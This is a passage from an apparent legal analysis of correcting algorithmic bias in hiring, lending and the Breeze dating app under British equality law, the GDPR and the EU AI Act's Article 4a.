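A tie-break is the correction most likely to qualify as positive action. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employer that treats two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05, and prefers the one from the under-represented group. They ask whether hiring a woman with a score of 0.90 instead of a man with a score of 0.92 would be lawful positive action, and warn that precise-looking scores make such questions harder for judges.

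This tie-break is closer to a group-specific threshold than it looks, because it gives the same result between a man and a woman as adding 0.05 to every woman's score. The employer can defend it only by showing that a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence of a difference in merit.

That argument is a good one for a gap of 0.02. If the scores are calibrated probabilities of doing the job well, and the two outcomes are independent, the man would succeed and the woman fail in 9.2% of such pairs. The woman would succeed and the man fail in 7.2%, and in the other 83.6% both would succeed or both would fail. The employer would also need records of roughly 1,600 past recruits at each score before it could be confident that the difference was real. Few employers have that many, so a court could reasonably call 0.90 and 0.92 "substantially equivalent".

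The employer would weaken this argument if it used the same small gap to choose between two men. If it always hires a man who scores 0.92 over a man who scores 0.90, it evidently thinks the difference matters. A consistent employer would treat scores within the band as tied for everyone and choose between tied men on some other ground.

The band must also be narrow. Kamiran and colleagues used a band from 0.4 to 0.6, which would treat a candidate with a 40% chance of success as equal to one with a 60% chance, and no court is likely to accept that.

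Even a preference limited to a narrow band needs a saving clause, so software cannot apply it alone. A person must be able to review the case of a man who lost the tie-break and reverse the decision, and that review must work in practice. Reviewing every case would be very expensive for a lender with thousands of applicants. Hacker and colleagues propose an "attenuated Marschall standard", under which people would review only cases of particular legal interest, such as individual hardship. This would make large-scale corrections workable, but the Court has not adopted it, and the lender would still need a way to recognise hardship among the people its software refuses.

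### What British law accepts as positive action

In Great Britain, the lender would rely on section 158 of the Equality Act. It applies if an organisation reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected with it, have different needs, or have disproportionately low participation in an activity. The organisation may then take any action that is a proportionate means of helping them overcome the disadvantage, meeting their needs, or encouraging them to take part. "Reasonably thinks" requires some evidence, which is difficult for a lender that has never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

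Section 159, which covers recruitment and promotion, is stricter. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other and the preference is proportionate. The employer must not have a policy of treating the group more favourably. Software that breaks every tie in favour of women looks very much like such a policy, so a British employer would do better to have a person decide each tie.

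#### The Hackney housing case

The Supreme Court considered section 158 in *R (Z) v Hackney London Borough Council* (2020). Agudas Israel Housing Association is a charity that provides social housing for Orthodox Jews. Demand from that community exceeded the supply of homes, so in practice nobody else could get one. Z, a mother of four who was not part of the community, urgently needed a larger home. She argued that the association, and the council that nominated tenants to it, had discriminated against her.

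The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The association had strong evidence of disadvantage, including poverty, overcrowding, and antisemitism in the private rental market. It owned only about 1% of the social housing in Hackney, so the effect on everyone else was small. Z's own need was pressing, but the Court held that proportionality meant weighing the benefit to one group against the disadvantage to others. It accepted a clear rule with no exception for individuals in Z's position.

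The British lender therefore seems to have more freedom than a British employer. Section 158 doesn't require equal merit or forbid a policy, and the Hackney case shows that a firm rule can be proportionate.

The comparison is limited because Agudas Israel was a charity serving one community, whereas the lender serves the public and would apply its correction to every applicant. The correction must also help group B, but of the 25 extra people in that group who get a loan, 15 can be expected to default, and a debt they cannot repay may leave them worse off. A court could well find that such a measure does not overcome a disadvantage. Extra support with applications, or a smaller first loan, would be easier to defend.

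#### The police recruits

*Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019) shows what can go wrong under section 159. Cheshire Police wanted more officers from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, was one of 127 candidates who passed the interview. The force treated all 127 as equally qualified and then gave priority to those with certain protected characteristics, and Furlong did not get a job.

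An employment tribunal found that the force had directly discriminated because of sex, race and sexual orientation. It did not believe that 127 people were equally good and considered the force's approach disproportionate. The decision does not bind other tribunals, but it follows naturally from the words "as qualified as".

An employer that sets a pass mark of 0.7 and then picks by ethnicity among everyone above it treats scores of 0.71 and 0.99 as equal, which repeats the force's mistake. Treating candidates as equal only within a score band 0.05 wide is far easier to defend, provided the employer sets the width by how well the score can distinguish candidates. The employer is running a quota if it instead widens the band until enough people from the preferred group get through.

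### Does the label assume that the model is neutral?

The argument so far has treated the uncorrected scores as fair and the correction as a departure from them. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, however, Weerts and colleagues argue that classifying every correction as positive action requires assuming that the data, the model or the decision rule is neutral, and that such assumptions are often false.

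#### Neutral data

As with the American health algorithm, the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about. If recruiters were slower to see ambition or self-confidence in women than in men, a model trained on their decisions will score women too low. A bank that checks only the transactions its analysts find suspicious will record fraud mainly where the analysts expect it.

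Like Kelly-Lyth, they reason that a model that reproduces discriminatory decisions is itself discriminatory. Correcting the measurement therefore removes an advantage that men had, without giving women one.

Replacing a bad target or collecting better records is therefore prevention. The bank could check some transactions at random, and the employer could ask trained assessors to judge candidates again. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) reports that Dutch organisations increasingly collect randomly selected data for this purpose. Equalising selection rates is much less suitable, because it does not identify the people the recruiters misjudged. An employer may know that prejudice affected past decisions without knowing which CVs it affected.

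#### Neutral models

Even with good data, a model can be less accurate for one group. Training minimises the average error over everybody, so a model too simple to capture both groups' patterns will fit the larger group's. For example, heart disease can present differently in women and men, so a model trained mostly on men may miss it in women.

Some measures can improve predictions for women without making them worse for men. Weerts and colleagues classify these measures as prevention because nobody loses, so there is no preference to justify. They include collecting more data on the smaller group, adding inputs that are informative about it, and giving its records more weight in training. Like Hellman, Weerts and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes use sex to interpret other inputs, such as symptoms. But they think adding a bonus to women's scores would almost certainly breach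 equal treatment, even if it made the scores more accurate.

Giving one group's records extra weight can distort a model's estimates. Suppose medical records cover 800 men, of whom 5% have a certain cancer, and 200 women, of whom 20% have it. The overall rate is 8%. If the developer copies the women's records until they number 800, the rate in the training data rises to 12.5%. A model trained on these data will tend to overestimate people's risk unless the developer adjusts for the copying.

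#### Neutral decisions

Accurate predictions do not determine what an organisation should do with them. Austria's public employment service predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and reduced support both for those with a better than 66% chance of short-term work and for those with less than a 25% chance of longer-term work. The service chose to spend less on the people with the worst prospects, although it described the system as objective. Sweden uses similar predictions to give such people more help.

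Medical appointments provide another example. Clinics often double-book patients who are likely to miss their appointment, so if one ethnic group has a higher predicted no-show rate, its members wait longer. Researchers found that a schedule designed to shorten the wait of the worst-off group cost about the same. Both schedules used the same predictions.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that comparing how different policies affect protected groups is part of preventing discrimination, although a policy that explicitly prefers one group could still be positive action. Of their two examples, the clinic's is closer to positive action, and may qualify as it, because its new objective refers to the groups directly. Austria could help everyone with poor prospects without knowing anybody's ethnicity.

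The argument gives roughly these results for the lender:

| Correction | What was wrong before | More natural label |
|---|---|---|
| Predict repayment instead of past staff decisions | The records reflected prejudice | Prevention |
| Add data that make predictions for group B more accurate | The model fitted group B badly | Prevention |
| Change the cut-off for everyone | The old cut-off did avoidable harm | Prevention |
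| Lower the cut-off for group B because its scores are too low | The model underestimated group B | Disputed |
| Equalise approval rates although the scores are accurate | Nothing in the model | Positive action |

### Real differences and overcorrection

The argument is weakest when the groups really differ in the outcome that matters. If members of group B default more often because they earn less, better data will confirm the difference. Hacker and colleagues note that the Court of Justice makes it easier to justify a disparity that reflects a "real difference" relevant to the decision. They agree that a firm must be free to correct a model that would discriminate unlawfully, since positive action law would otherwise force the firm to break the ban on discrimination. But if the lender could have justified the disparity, there was no unlawful discrimination to prevent, and removing the disparity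 looks like positive action.

So whether the correction counts as positive action depends on whether the original model would have passed the test for indirect discrimination. The lender has to decide this before any court does, and a mistake either way could expose it to a discrimination claim.

Prejudice and real differences often occur together. In the north–south example, staff approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose that unprejudiced staff would have approved 45% of group B. Raising group B's rate from 30% to 45% would then prevent discrimination, and raising it further to 60% would be positive action. A correction that imposes demographic parity raises the rate all the way to 60%. The lender's records contain only the figures 60% and 30%, which are equally consistent with a fair rate of 35% or 55%, so the lender needs other evidence to determine where preventing discrimination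 ends and positive action begins.

Weerts and colleagues recognise this risk of overcorrection, but they also question the boundary between positive action and preventing discrimination. Group B's lower income may result from past discrimination, so treating today's income distribution as neutral is, in their view, another version of the same fallacy. They propose a positive duty to "do no harm". This is a strong moral argument, but it goes too far as an account of present law, because the directives and the Equality Act both treat positive action as distinct from avoiding discrimination, and judges need a boundary between the two.

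British law raises a further problem, which the paper does not address because it is about EU law. Under *James v Eastleigh*, the wish to prevent discrimination is no defence, so a lower cut-off for group B is direct discrimination whatever the lender calls it. Sections 158 and 159 might excuse it, but the lender could not rely on them while insisting that the measure is not positive action. It could then argue only that applicants with equal scores were not comparable, which is risky. Calling a correction prevention is therefore most useful when the correction applies one better rule to everyone.

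In the summer of 2025, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Netherlands, mostly from public and semi-public organisations. None reported using the standard debiasing methods from the research literature, and several were reluctant to use them or opposed to them. Weerts prefers to find the cause of a disparity and fix that. Weerts considers improving accuracy and data to be generally clear cases of preventing discrimination, but when the cause is inequality in society, Weerts considers the boundary between prevention and positive action a complicated normative question.

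The Institute's accompanying guidance, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), takes the same approach. Under this guidance, an organisation may not use an algorithm, such as a fraud-detection system, if it selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can find a solution.

### The Breeze decision

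In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had to decide whether a correction was positive action or the prevention of discrimination. Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly active users, had asked the Institute whether it could correct its own algorithm. Anyone in the Netherlands can complain to the Institute about discrimination, and companies can ask it to assess their own practices.

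Breeze has no chat function. If two users like each other's profiles, the app prompts them to arrange a date and charges them for it. The app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so users depend almost entirely on what the algorithm selects. On many other apps, people who dislike the suggestions can keep scrolling.

Breeze's algorithm estimated the chance that two people would match, and favoured profiles with a higher chance. It learned from the text of people's profiles and from which profiles they and others had liked. Breeze did not ask for users' ethnicity, and in 2023 it kept their photographs separate from the algorithm. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how the algorithm calculated a match percentage.

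Some Breeze users complained in a survey that their suggestions were not ethnically diverse enough. The company then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. It reasoned that people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group and most of its users were light-skinned, so dark-skinned users had lower match percentages and the algorithm selected them less often.

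A small preference among users can become a large difference in whose profiles the app shows. Suppose ten profiles are available for a user. Eight have an estimated 10% chance of a match, and two have 9%. If the app shows five that day and always chooses from the profiles with the highest estimate, each of the eight has a 62.5% chance of appearing and the other two have none.

Breeze asked the Institute two questions:

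- Could it adapt the algorithm to promote diversity among its users?
- How far could it go beyond compensating for ethnic discrimination, and take measures that raised dark-skinned users' chances of a match, even if this looked like favouring them?

#### What the Institute decided

The Institute first held that the Dutch Equal Treatment Act applied. The Act forbids businesses to discriminate in offering goods and services, and Breeze provided a service even though joining was free. Under the Institute's broad interpretation of access, an app that works noticeably worse for dark-skinned people gives them less access to the service.

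It then said that people may prefer whomever they like when they look for a date, but that Breeze was not entitled to amplify those preferences.

The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm did not use ethnicity, skin colour or photographs. It did find indirect discrimination, because the algorithm looked neutral but disadvantaged dark-skinned users by showing their profiles less often.

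Breeze had offered no justification for this, so in answer to the first question, the Institute found that Breeze was both allowed to adapt its algorithm and obliged to prevent the discriminatory effect.

On the second question, the Institute held that such measures would not be preferential treatment, the Dutch term for this kind of positive action. Under the Act, preferential treatment means putting women or members of an ethnic or cultural minority in a privileged position to reduce existing inequality. The Institute reasoned that dark-skinned users would then appear "'only' as often as the other users" (translation quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*). That would bring them up to an equal position, so the strict conditions for preferential treatment did not apply.

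*The Neutrality Fallacy* argues for this and cites the decision with approval. But the Institute did not say that Breeze could show dark-skinned users more often than everyone else. It took the second question to be about compensating for a disadvantage, so its answer covers corrections only up to the point of equality.

#### How much weight the decision can bear

The Institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are advisory, so this one did not bind Breeze. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the decision as one of the first in Europe to apply traditional non-discrimination law to an algorithm, and point out several gaps in it.

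The Institute accepted the company's account of the facts without statistics on how often the app showed each group. Studies of online dating in Europe and the United States support the assumption about people's preferences, and recommendation algorithms often favour what is already popular. The disparity was therefore plausible, but nobody had measured it.

The Institute also did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the disparity. Breeze had little reason to defend its algorithm, since it was asking for permission to fix it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a defence might have succeeded, in which case Breeze would not have discriminated unlawfully. Matching people is plausibly a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would. Necessity would be harder to show, because a court would ask whether another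 workable algorithm did less harm.

This gap affects the Institute's central holding that the law allowed Breeze to reduce the disparity whether or not the disparity was unlawful. According to Hacker and colleagues, doubts about positive action begin when a firm corrects a disparity that it could have justified. The Institute avoided those doubts by treating equal exposure as the natural baseline.

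Equal exposure is a reasonable baseline for dating, since it would be strange to say that one ethnic group deserves more attention than another. In lending, however, there is a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently, which is how likely they are to repay. The decision supports a lender that corrects a model that underrates group B, but it offers little support to a lender that equalises approval rates when its scores are accurate.

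Finally, the Institute did not choose a fairness metric. It said that Breeze must not amplify its users' preferences, but left open whether the app may reproduce them. In the example with ten profiles, where the two less popular users were never shown, exposure in proportion to match percentage would show each of them on about 46% of days and each of the others on about 51%. Only strictly equal exposure, which would show everyone on 50% of days, gives the equal frequency that the Institute described.

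### What Breeze did next

Breeze still had to find a way to make the correction without ethnicity data. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest targeting the likely cause, the algorithm's tendency to favour popular people. The app could make every suggestion mutual, so that somebody who sees ten profiles also appears to those ten people. That would limit the most popular users' exposure, though nobody has shown how far it would help dark-skinned users. Changes outside the software could also matter. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims, and it now lets couples choose another place.

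Thomas Crul, the Breeze researcher who had discovered the problem, spoke about it at a conference in September 2024. The abstract of his talk, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024), describes consulting experts and attempting an audit that complied with privacy law, but it gives no results.

The best evidence of how the system now works is the company's public explanation, last updated on 18 November 2026. Breeze still aims to maximise the number of dates and still selects profiles using estimated match probabilities. It has taken at least one step against ethnic bias. Users can join communities, some of them based on nationality or ethnicity, and the algorithm ignores what a community is about because using this "could introduce biases we want to prevent". The algorithm does consider how often a person has liked members of a community they share, and the company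 acknowledges that this can still reflect preferences connected with ethnicity.

Breeze also guarantees that if one user likes another's profile, the other user will see theirs. This is a partial version of the mutual suggestions that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss. But the guarantee helps only people to whom the algorithm has already shown a suitable profile, and new users still mostly see profiles that are popular in general.

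The algorithm has changed in a way that could make matters worse. It now converts each profile's photographs and text into a numerical representation and compares it with the average of the profiles a user has accepted before. Photographs can carry information about skin colour, so a user who has mostly accepted light-skinned people may now be shown more light-skinned people because of their skin colour. The Institute found that Breeze did not discriminate directly partly because the algorithm did not use photographs, so that finding no longer describes the app.

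The explanation does not mention the 2023 decision or give figures on how often each group appears. More than three years after the Institute told Breeze to prevent the disparity, there is no public evidence that it has shrunk.

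## May an organisation hold the data that fairness testing needs?

When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze to stop its app from disadvantaging dark-skinned people, Breeze had no record of its users' ethnicity. It would have had to collect that information to measure the problem, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits collecting it.

The ban covers collecting and storing data as well as using them. It applies to data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, religion or other beliefs, politics, or membership of a trade union. It also applies to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, to genetic data, and to biometric data that identify someone. Because of the word "revealing", the ban still applies when an organisation works out people's ethnicity from other information.

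The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers four of the six grounds in EU equality law (ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation), but not sex or age. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, concludes that a developer can therefore correct a recruitment system for bias by sex or age under the ordinary GDPR rules. Those rules still require a lawful basis under Article 6, such as consent, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that people's own rights do not override. For the other four grounds, the developer also needs an exception to the ban.

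The ban is partly an anti-discrimination measure. A 1973 Council of Europe resolution recommended that organisations generally not record information that might lead to unfair discrimination. This helps protect people from a prejudiced clerk, who will find it harder to turn them down for their religion if the file doesn't mention it. It gives much less protection against a model that can find proxies for religion.

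### Why the GDPR's own exceptions rarely help

Article 9 has ten exceptions, five of which might cover fairness testing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) examined each of the five in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* and concluded that in most circumstances none applies. The paper is also a chapter of van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

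An organisation can ask people for explicit consent to hold this data, but under the GDPR consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and it is not freely given if people would suffer for refusing. Job applicants may fear that an employer will reject them if they decline to state their ethnicity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, therefore considers consent an unsuitable basis for most processing of data about current or future employees. People who badly need a loan may similarly fear that a lender will reject them if they refuse.

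An employer could wait until it has filled the post and then ask the rejected applicants for their data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that this makes consent more plausible, but that people can still refuse, and if too many do, the sample will not be representative.

When some applicants decline to give their ethnicity, the data can hide a disparity completely. The lender in the first section approved 78% of majority applicants and 66% of minority applicants. Suppose it asks all of them for their ethnicity after the decision. Among majority applicants, 60% answer, whatever the outcome. Among minority applicants, 60% of those who got a loan answer but only 30% of those who were refused, perhaps because they no longer trust the lender. The approval rate in the resulting data is 78% for the majority and 80% for the minority, so the lender would conclude that it has no problem.

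Consent works better where the organisation has little power over people and they lose nothing by refusing. A dating app could add an optional question about ethnicity, though the users who skip it may differ from those who answer.

The other four exceptions are narrower:

- The exception for employment and social protection law applies only if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing.
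- The exception for legal claims needs an actual or imminent claim. A firm that wants to avoid being sued one day cannot use it.
- The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research and statistics both require a basis in EU or national law.

So three of the four depend on lawmakers. In 2023, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no EU member state that had passed a suitable law. The UK had one, but it had left the EU. When the GDPR was a draft, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that the regulation should explicitly allow data collection to combat discrimination, but lawmakers did not adopt the suggestion.

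Some equality lawyers disagree with this reading, and one has written of a need to "myth bust" the idea that data protection law is an obstacle. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no detailed argument for the lawyers' view. The two seem to be right about the GDPR alone, because the wording of its exceptions is hard to read any other way.

### Should there be a new exception?

The main argument for letting organisations hold this data is that they could check their own systems for discrimination. Equality bodies could also inspect those systems more easily, and so could researchers if firms shared their data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that people might trust an organisation more if they knew it tested for discrimination, but they do not think this argument is very strong.

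There are several arguments against letting organisations hold these data. Europe's two highest courts on fundamental rights accept that storing personal data can interfere with the right to privacy, even if nobody looks at them. Stored data can also leak, or somebody may later use them for a purpose that nobody foresaw. For example, the Dutch population register recorded people's religion before the German occupation, and this helped the Nazis to find Jewish residents. A firm might also use fairness testing as a pretext for collecting sensitive data far beyond what it needs. These risks fall mainly on the minorities whom the testing is supposed to protect.

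Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that an exception was justified yet, though they thought it would become more justified as methods improved. Their last objection was that practitioners were not ready to use one. Interview studies from 2019 and 2021 had found that practitioners lacked accurate data, did not always know which groups to examine, and had few good examples of the correction techniques in use.

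This objection is stronger against correcting bias than against measuring it. Weerts's interviews with Dutch data professionals suggest that correction techniques are still little used. But a lender that wants to compare approval rates by ethnicity needs only the data and simple arithmetic.

The risk of misuse is harder to answer because better methods don't remove it. It mainly affects how narrow an exception should be, which the EU has debated for five years.

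### The first EU exception: Article 10(5)

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data where strictly necessary for "bias monitoring, detection and correction" (draft Article 10(5)). A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses one. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance.

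The draft gave only examples of the safeguards a provider should adopt, such as encryption. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this seemed to let the provider decide what was appropriate. The final Act of 2024 addressed much of that criticism. It listed six conditions and dropped the word "monitoring".

Article 10(5) was still narrow in three ways, as van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. It covered only high-risk systems, and only their providers, although a deployer often knows much more about the people a system affects. It was also tied to a provider's duty to examine its datasets for bias, so on van Bekkum's reading it did not extend to bias from the algorithm's design or from how people use it.

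Nobody was ever able to rely on Article 10(5). Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 27 July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, replaced paragraph 5 with a new Article 4a.

### The present EU exception: Article 4a

The first paragraph of Article 4a repeats the old rule for providers of high-risk systems almost word for word. The second extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

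| Organisation | Within Article 10(5)? | Within Article 4a? |
|---|---|---|
| Lender that built its own credit model | Yes | Yes |
| Lender using another firm's credit model | No | Yes |
| Motor insurer | No | Yes |
| Dating app | No | Yes |

The second paragraph covers only biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a motor insurer may test its prices by ethnicity under this rule but does not have to. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data.

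#### What "strictly necessary" requires

Both paragraphs allow processing only to the extent that it is strictly necessary. The phrase comes from the case law of the Court of Justice, and the Court has applied it severely. In 2010 the Court annulled rules on publishing the names of people who received EU farm subsidies, because lawmakers could have pursued the same aim with less intrusion. In 2014 it struck down the directive on storing phone and internet records, partly because its rules were too imprecise to limit the intrusion to what was strictly necessary.

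Van Bekkum concludes from these cases that a provider has to define exactly which bias it is looking for and how the data will help. It should use a less intrusive method if one would work, and a sample instead of the whole dataset if a sample is enough. It should keep the data only briefly, since the risk of a breach grows with time.

A lender can work out roughly how large a sample it needs. Suppose one applicant in six belongs to an ethnic minority, and the true approval rates are 78% for the majority and 66% for the minority. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs to know the ethnicity of about 850 applicants. If the minority's approval rate were 72%, halving the gap, it would need about 3,100. How much data is strictly necessary therefore depends on how small a disparity the lender is trying to detect, and Article 4a does not specify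 a size.

#### The six conditions

An organisation relying on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation sets technical limits on reusing the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
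4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Van Bekkum notes that a developer needs a representative sample of real data to create them. A lender cannot use synthetic data to learn how often it refuses minority applicants if nobody has measured that.

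Anonymous data are a more serious alternative. The lender could ask applicants to fill in an anonymous form giving only their ethnicity and whether they got the loan. That would be enough to compare approval rates but not to test for equalised odds, because the lender learns only years later who repaid and must then match each repayment record to that person's ethnicity. The lender's choice of fairness metric therefore affects what data it may hold.

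The fourth condition makes it difficult to bring in outsiders. Ruohonen concludes that European software engineers would break it by sharing their data with overseas specialists in unbiased AI. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. But a lender that finds a disparity in a model it bought cannot send the records to the vendor, who may be the only one able to retrain the model. The lender could send only summary figures, which may not be enough to find the cause.

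The fifth condition fits a single test better than continuous checking. Ruohonen points out that many firms keep retraining their models after launch. Each new version could bring the bias back, and by then the firm may have deleted the data that would reveal it. To check again, the firm has to ask a new sample of people for their data.

#### The lawful basis

Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR, so an organisation also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For providers of high-risk systems, van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis, because the Act requires them to examine their data for bias.

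That reasoning does not apply to the organisations that Article 4a added, because the second paragraph creates no obligation for them to rely on. A private firm would probably have to rely on legitimate interests instead, and van Bekkum accepts that protecting people from discrimination is a legitimate interest. But the firm would then have to tell people what it is doing and let them object, which brings back the problem of unrepresentative samples. Even providers of high-risk systems may need to rely on legitimate interests for now, because the same package of amendments postponed their duties.

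### What changed for Breeze

Article 10(5) would not have given Breeze an exception, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. Van Bekkum adds that the bias may have come from the app's users or its algorithm, and examining the training data would not fix bias from either source.

Article 4a removes both obstacles. Breeze develops and runs an AI system, and it no longer matters that the system is not high-risk. The article's second paragraph does not mention training datasets, so it appears to cover bias that arises while the app is in use. It emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as Breeze's do, since the profiles it shows determine which likes it can learn from.

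The type of bias also qualifies, because the Racial Equality Directive prohibits ethnic discrimination in services, and the Institute found indirect discrimination under the Dutch Act. Breeze would have a weaker case for testing for bias by religion, because EU directives do not cover religious discrimination in services. It would probably have to argue that the bias harmed fundamental rights.

Breeze could also show why it needs personal data. It has to link each person's ethnicity to its own logs, because users do not know how often the app has shown their profile to other people and so could not report this in an anonymous survey. A random sample of users would be enough. Breeze could invite them to state their ethnicity, store the answers under codes, compare how often the app showed each group's profiles, and then delete the answers.

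It is less clear how Breeze could then correct the bias. Making every suggestion mutual, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius propose, would need ethnicity data only to check whether it worked. Boosting dark-skinned users' profiles would require Breeze to keep every user's ethnicity for as long as the boost lasted. Breeze could hardly delete the data "once the bias has been corrected", because the bias would return once the data was gone. Article 4a permits correction as well as detection, but an indefinite correction is difficult to reconcile with the fifth condition. No court has ruled on this.

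### The dispute over Article 4a

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for Article 4a set a lower standard. It would have required processing to be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary", including for high-risk systems.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked lawmakers to restore the requirement of strict necessity, but did not reject the extension. They also wanted the exception to apply outside high-risk systems only where the risk from bias was sufficiently serious. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and the European Disability Forum also criticised the proposal.

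Disability shows why a looser rule would be risky. A hiring tool may work well for wheelchair users and badly for people with a speech impairment, so to test it properly, the employer needs to know which disability each person has, not only whether they have one. Such detailed health data are more sensitive, and because the groups are small, people are easier to identify even without their names.

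Lawmakers met the data protection authorities' first request by requiring strict necessity in both paragraphs of the final text and applying all six conditions to everyone. They met the second only in part, because a bias can be likely to lead to unlawful discrimination without being especially serious.

The change of wording may matter less than the dispute suggests. The Court of Justice had already held, in several judgments cited by van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, that exceptions to data protection must apply only so far as is strictly necessary, so it might well have read "necessary" the same way. The stricter wording is still a clear warning to firms deciding whether to collect data.

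The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives two reasons for the extension. A deployer's actions can cause harmful bias, and such bias can occur in systems that are not classed as high-risk. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect exclude some groups from public services.

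This convincingly addresses the old limits, which strangely allowed a software company to test a credit model but forbade the bank that uses it on real customers from doing so. The objection about surveillance remains, because far more organisations can now decide for themselves that they need sensitive data. Whether the conditions restrain them will depend on how closely regulators check the records that the sixth condition requires.

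The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill. One was an exception for special category data that end up in an AI system's training data despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. This exception would help little with fairness testing, because a firm that tests for bias collects the data on purpose. The July 2026 regulation amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation safety and machinery, but it contains none of the proposed GDPR changes and leaves Article 9 as it was.

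### The UK's equality monitoring condition

In the UK, an exception in paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process special category data if this is necessary to identify, or keep under review, whether groups have equality of opportunity or treatment. The purpose must be to enable such equality to be promoted or maintained. The exception covers data on ethnicity, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation.

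The condition is not limited to AI, to any sector or to high-risk uses, and it does not require consent. The organisation needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and a written policy on how it protects the data and when it deletes them. If a person asks in writing, the organisation must stop using their data within a reasonable period. It also cannot rely on the condition if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.

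The condition's most important limit is that it excludes processing "for the purposes of measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject". This limit affects each stage of correction differently.

The law plainly allows testing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in the 2023 version of its guidance on AI. An employer wants to know whether its CV-scoring software discriminates by religion, so it relies on paragraph 8 to collect the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants and compare the results.

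It is less clear whether an organisation may use the data to train a model. A lender that reweights past records or adds a fairness penalty makes no decision about the people in those records, so the exclusion should not apply. But the condition covers identifying inequality and keeping it under review, and changing a model goes beyond that. The lender can argue that the law allows monitoring so that organisations will act on the results. This reading is reasonable, though a cautious lawyer might want the regulator to confirm it.

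A group-specific threshold falls outside the condition because the lender looks up an applicant's ethnicity to decide that applicant's case. The borderline band of Kamiran and colleagues falls outside it for the same reason.

| Use of ethnicity data | EU, Article 4a | UK, paragraph 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single test of results by group | Yes, if strictly necessary | Yes |
| Regular monitoring | Difficult, because of the deletion rule | Yes |
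| Correction during training | Yes, if strictly necessary | Probably |
| Group-specific threshold | Doubtful | No |

The UK rule is therefore more permissive than the EU's about monitoring but stricter about live decisions. The lender in the first section, whose lawyers were nervous about recording ethnicity, could lawfully have recorded it for a test, as could the firms that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation interviewed in 2020. Those firms also feared how customers would react, which was a better reason for not recording it than the law was.

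The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the equality monitoring condition in place. It relaxed the rules on automated decisions, but kept tighter limits on significant decisions that software makes alone using special category data. These decisions need the person's explicit consent unless they meet a substantial public interest condition and are either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Equality monitoring cannot serve as that condition because it excludes decisions about individuals. A lender that wanted its software to automatically apply different thresholds to different ethnic groups would probably need explicit consent from every applicant. The Information Commissioner's Office put its guidance on AI under review after the Act passed.

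### Lawful data and unlawful use

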